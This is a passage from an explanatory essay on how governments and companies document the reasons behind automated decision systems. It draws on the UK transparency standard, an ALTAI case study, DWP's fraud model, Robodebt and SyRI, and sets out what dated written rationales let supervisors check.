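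Nobody knows how many tools lack a published record. According to *Working in the open*, a roadmap from the Government Digital Service (GDS), by the end of 2025 ministries had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. That leaves out any tools nobody had identified. The target also didn't include other public bodies, such as agencies that deal with the public, although GDS's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* lists them among those that must publish. For the wider public sector, including local councils, the standard is only a recommendation.

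A legal duty doesn't guarantee useful answers. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reported that many were hard to find or not very informative.

One explanation is that developers see documentation as a low priority. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, cite research in which it is seen as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary in an industry where people juggle several projects. According to the guidance for the British form, writing it takes an estimated three to five hours once a team has the information. Finding the information is probably harder, especially if the people who made the choices have left.

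### Four assessments of one product

Two careful people can also fill in the same form very differently. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) tested this by applying the EU's assessment list to software that recommends second-hand goods on a Norwegian marketplace, which had bought the software ready-made. The three researchers, from the Norwegian institute SINTEF, each answered the whole list independently, and two employees of the marketplace answered it together.

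One of the researchers scored transparency at zero, the other two gave it about 3, and the marketplace gave it about 4. The four assessments agreed only partly, mainly on low scores for technical robustness.

The high score is surprising because the marketplace's own managers could not answer several questions about how the product worked. Their technical lead explained, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The online form has no "don't know" option, so everyone had to guess, and the company's guesses about its own product may well have been generous.

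Tokas and colleagues conclude that the list is useful for structuring a discussion but not for measuring trustworthiness. The study covers one product, and they warn that its scores don't carry over to fields such as banking. They chose not to request the supplier's confidential documents because they wanted to work with the information a typical buyer has. Better documents would presumably have reduced the disagreement, but not the part that came from differences in values. A supervisor who receives a completed ALTAI from a bank should ask who filled it in and what information they had.

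### Why reasons go missing

A bank that bought its loan system, like the marketplace, has to ask its supplier why the system was designed as it was. The British guidance advises public bodies to go through the questions with a reluctant supplier and show that the questions are too general to reveal trade secrets. A bank has more leverage before it signs the contract, and could write a requirement to explain the design into the terms.

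**The reasons may have been written later.** The British guidance recommends starting the record while a team is still designing its tool. DWP published its record in December 2025, but its fairness assessment covers the model's use from April 2024, so the model had been running for at least twenty months by then. DWP may have had good internal papers from the start, but a reader of the published record can't tell which reasons guided the original decision and which the department added once it had results to report.

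Sometimes the public learns why an organisation deployed a system only because someone asks. The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends which immigration cases staff should look at next. During an investigation into an information request, the Home Office told the ICO, the country's information regulator, that the wider programme was meant to save staff time for casework.

**The organisation keeps them secret.** Secrecy is justifiable in fraud control. If DWP published the features its model uses, a fraudster could change an application to avoid them. An earlier minister gave this reason for refusing to publish the model's trial results, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. DWP has since published a general figure for the model's performance, so it evidently doesn't consider all such results dangerous to publish.

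The argument about fraud doesn't justify everything DWP left out. Knowing that DWP had considered fixed rules in a particular year and found them less accurate, for example, would not help anyone commit fraud. The British guidance similarly suggests that a body can often publish how a tool fits into its decision process even when it has to withhold technical details.

The bank's business model is the sensitive part, because competitors would like to know that it earns €1,500 on a typical loan. The bank could give the figures to its supervisor and tell applicants only that it sets the limit where expected losses exceed expected earnings. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that AI developers increasingly share information privately, which cannot replace public disclosure. That concern is fair for general claims of safety, but a profit margin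 is better suited to confidential disclosure, provided that the supervisor checks it.

An organisation may leave out its real motive for using a system because that motive looks bad. Suppose the bank bought the scoring system mainly to employ fewer loan officers, but its public statement mentions only faster and more consistent decisions. The statement may be true, but it omits the reason officers now have so little time for each file, which is what an applicant would most want to know.

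Saving money is a legitimate aim, and forms can make it easier for organisations to admit. Canada's questionnaire lists lower costs as an ordinary answer, and the invented British council openly mentions its staff savings. If a public statement omits a motive, the business case is the best place to look for it, because managers rarely approve a purchase without a forecast of what it will save.

### Robodebt and SyRI

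Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can follow when a government doesn't write down the true basis of a system. The scheme used a simple automated calculation with no AI. The government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the tax office's figures for their annual income, and demanded repayment if the two didn't match.

The error came from averaging annual income across the whole year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half, the software could divide the income by 26 fortnights and assume A$1,000 in each. The person then appeared to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits. Staff had previously asked employers for the missing details, but the scheme left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old.

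The government unlawfully claimed over A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it stopped relying on averaging in late 2019. In July 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the law. Yet the proposal that ministers considered in 2015 didn't mention averaging and indicated that no change in the law was necessary. It included expected savings of more than A$1 billion.

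A form asking officials to list alternatives wouldn't have stopped those who were prepared to leave out legal advice. But a public record of how the scheme calculated debts would have let welfare lawyers spot the flaw in 2016 without having to work it out from their clients' letters. The commission also wanted to end the special secrecy of cabinet documents, but the government declined.

The Dutch government had reasons for its SyRI system but withheld the details needed to test them. SyRI combined data from many public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators or the threshold, because people could adjust their behaviour to them. When civil rights groups sued, it told the court that the system was fairly simple and didn't learn by itself.

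In February 2020, the district court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim for SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system. But it said it could not verify the government's description of SyRI because it had not seen how the system worked. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI lacked sufficient safeguards and transparency, and so violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government didn't appeal. Because it had kept SyRI's workings secret, it lost the whole system, including any uses it might have been able to justify.

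The British advances model raises a similar problem because DWP also keeps the features and the threshold secret. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias", while DWP has minimal concerns about discrimination. The Dutch judgment doesn't bind British courts. British claimants can draw on more evidence than the Dutch claimants could, including the control group and a published fairness assessment, but they can't examine the features themselves.

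### What is a dated reason worth?

Written reasons are useful even though some organisations write whatever sounds best and keep their real motives out of the file. The royal commission could show what had gone wrong with Robodebt largely because the legal advice of 2014 and the proposal of 2015 both survived with their dates. Anyone who compares them can see what the proposal left out. Without the legal advice, the officials could have maintained that nobody had foreseen the problem.

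An imperfect rationale can also commit an organisation to further action. In its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model but said it would retrain it, since retraining could reduce the measured disparities. The December 2025 record describes retraining as normal maintenance and doesn't mention whether the promised retraining had taken place. A claimant's adviser can now ask for the retraining date and for the disparities before and after.

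Outside bodies already use these documents. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK, used the fairness assessment and the published record when it examined the model, and was satisfied that safeguards were in place. Both documents are DWP's own account, so this was only a partial check, but questioning DWP would have been even harder without them.

The bank could do the same with its limit. Suppose its credit committee's October minutes show that it lowered the limit from 20 to 15 per cent because each loan had become €500 more expensive to fund. If funding costs return to their old level by June and the limit is still 15 per cent, either the committee forgot to review it or funding was never the main reason, and a supervisor can ask which. If the committee recorded only "prudent risk management" as its reason, the supervisor has nothing to check, because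 that could equally justify a limit of 5, 15 or 20 per cent.
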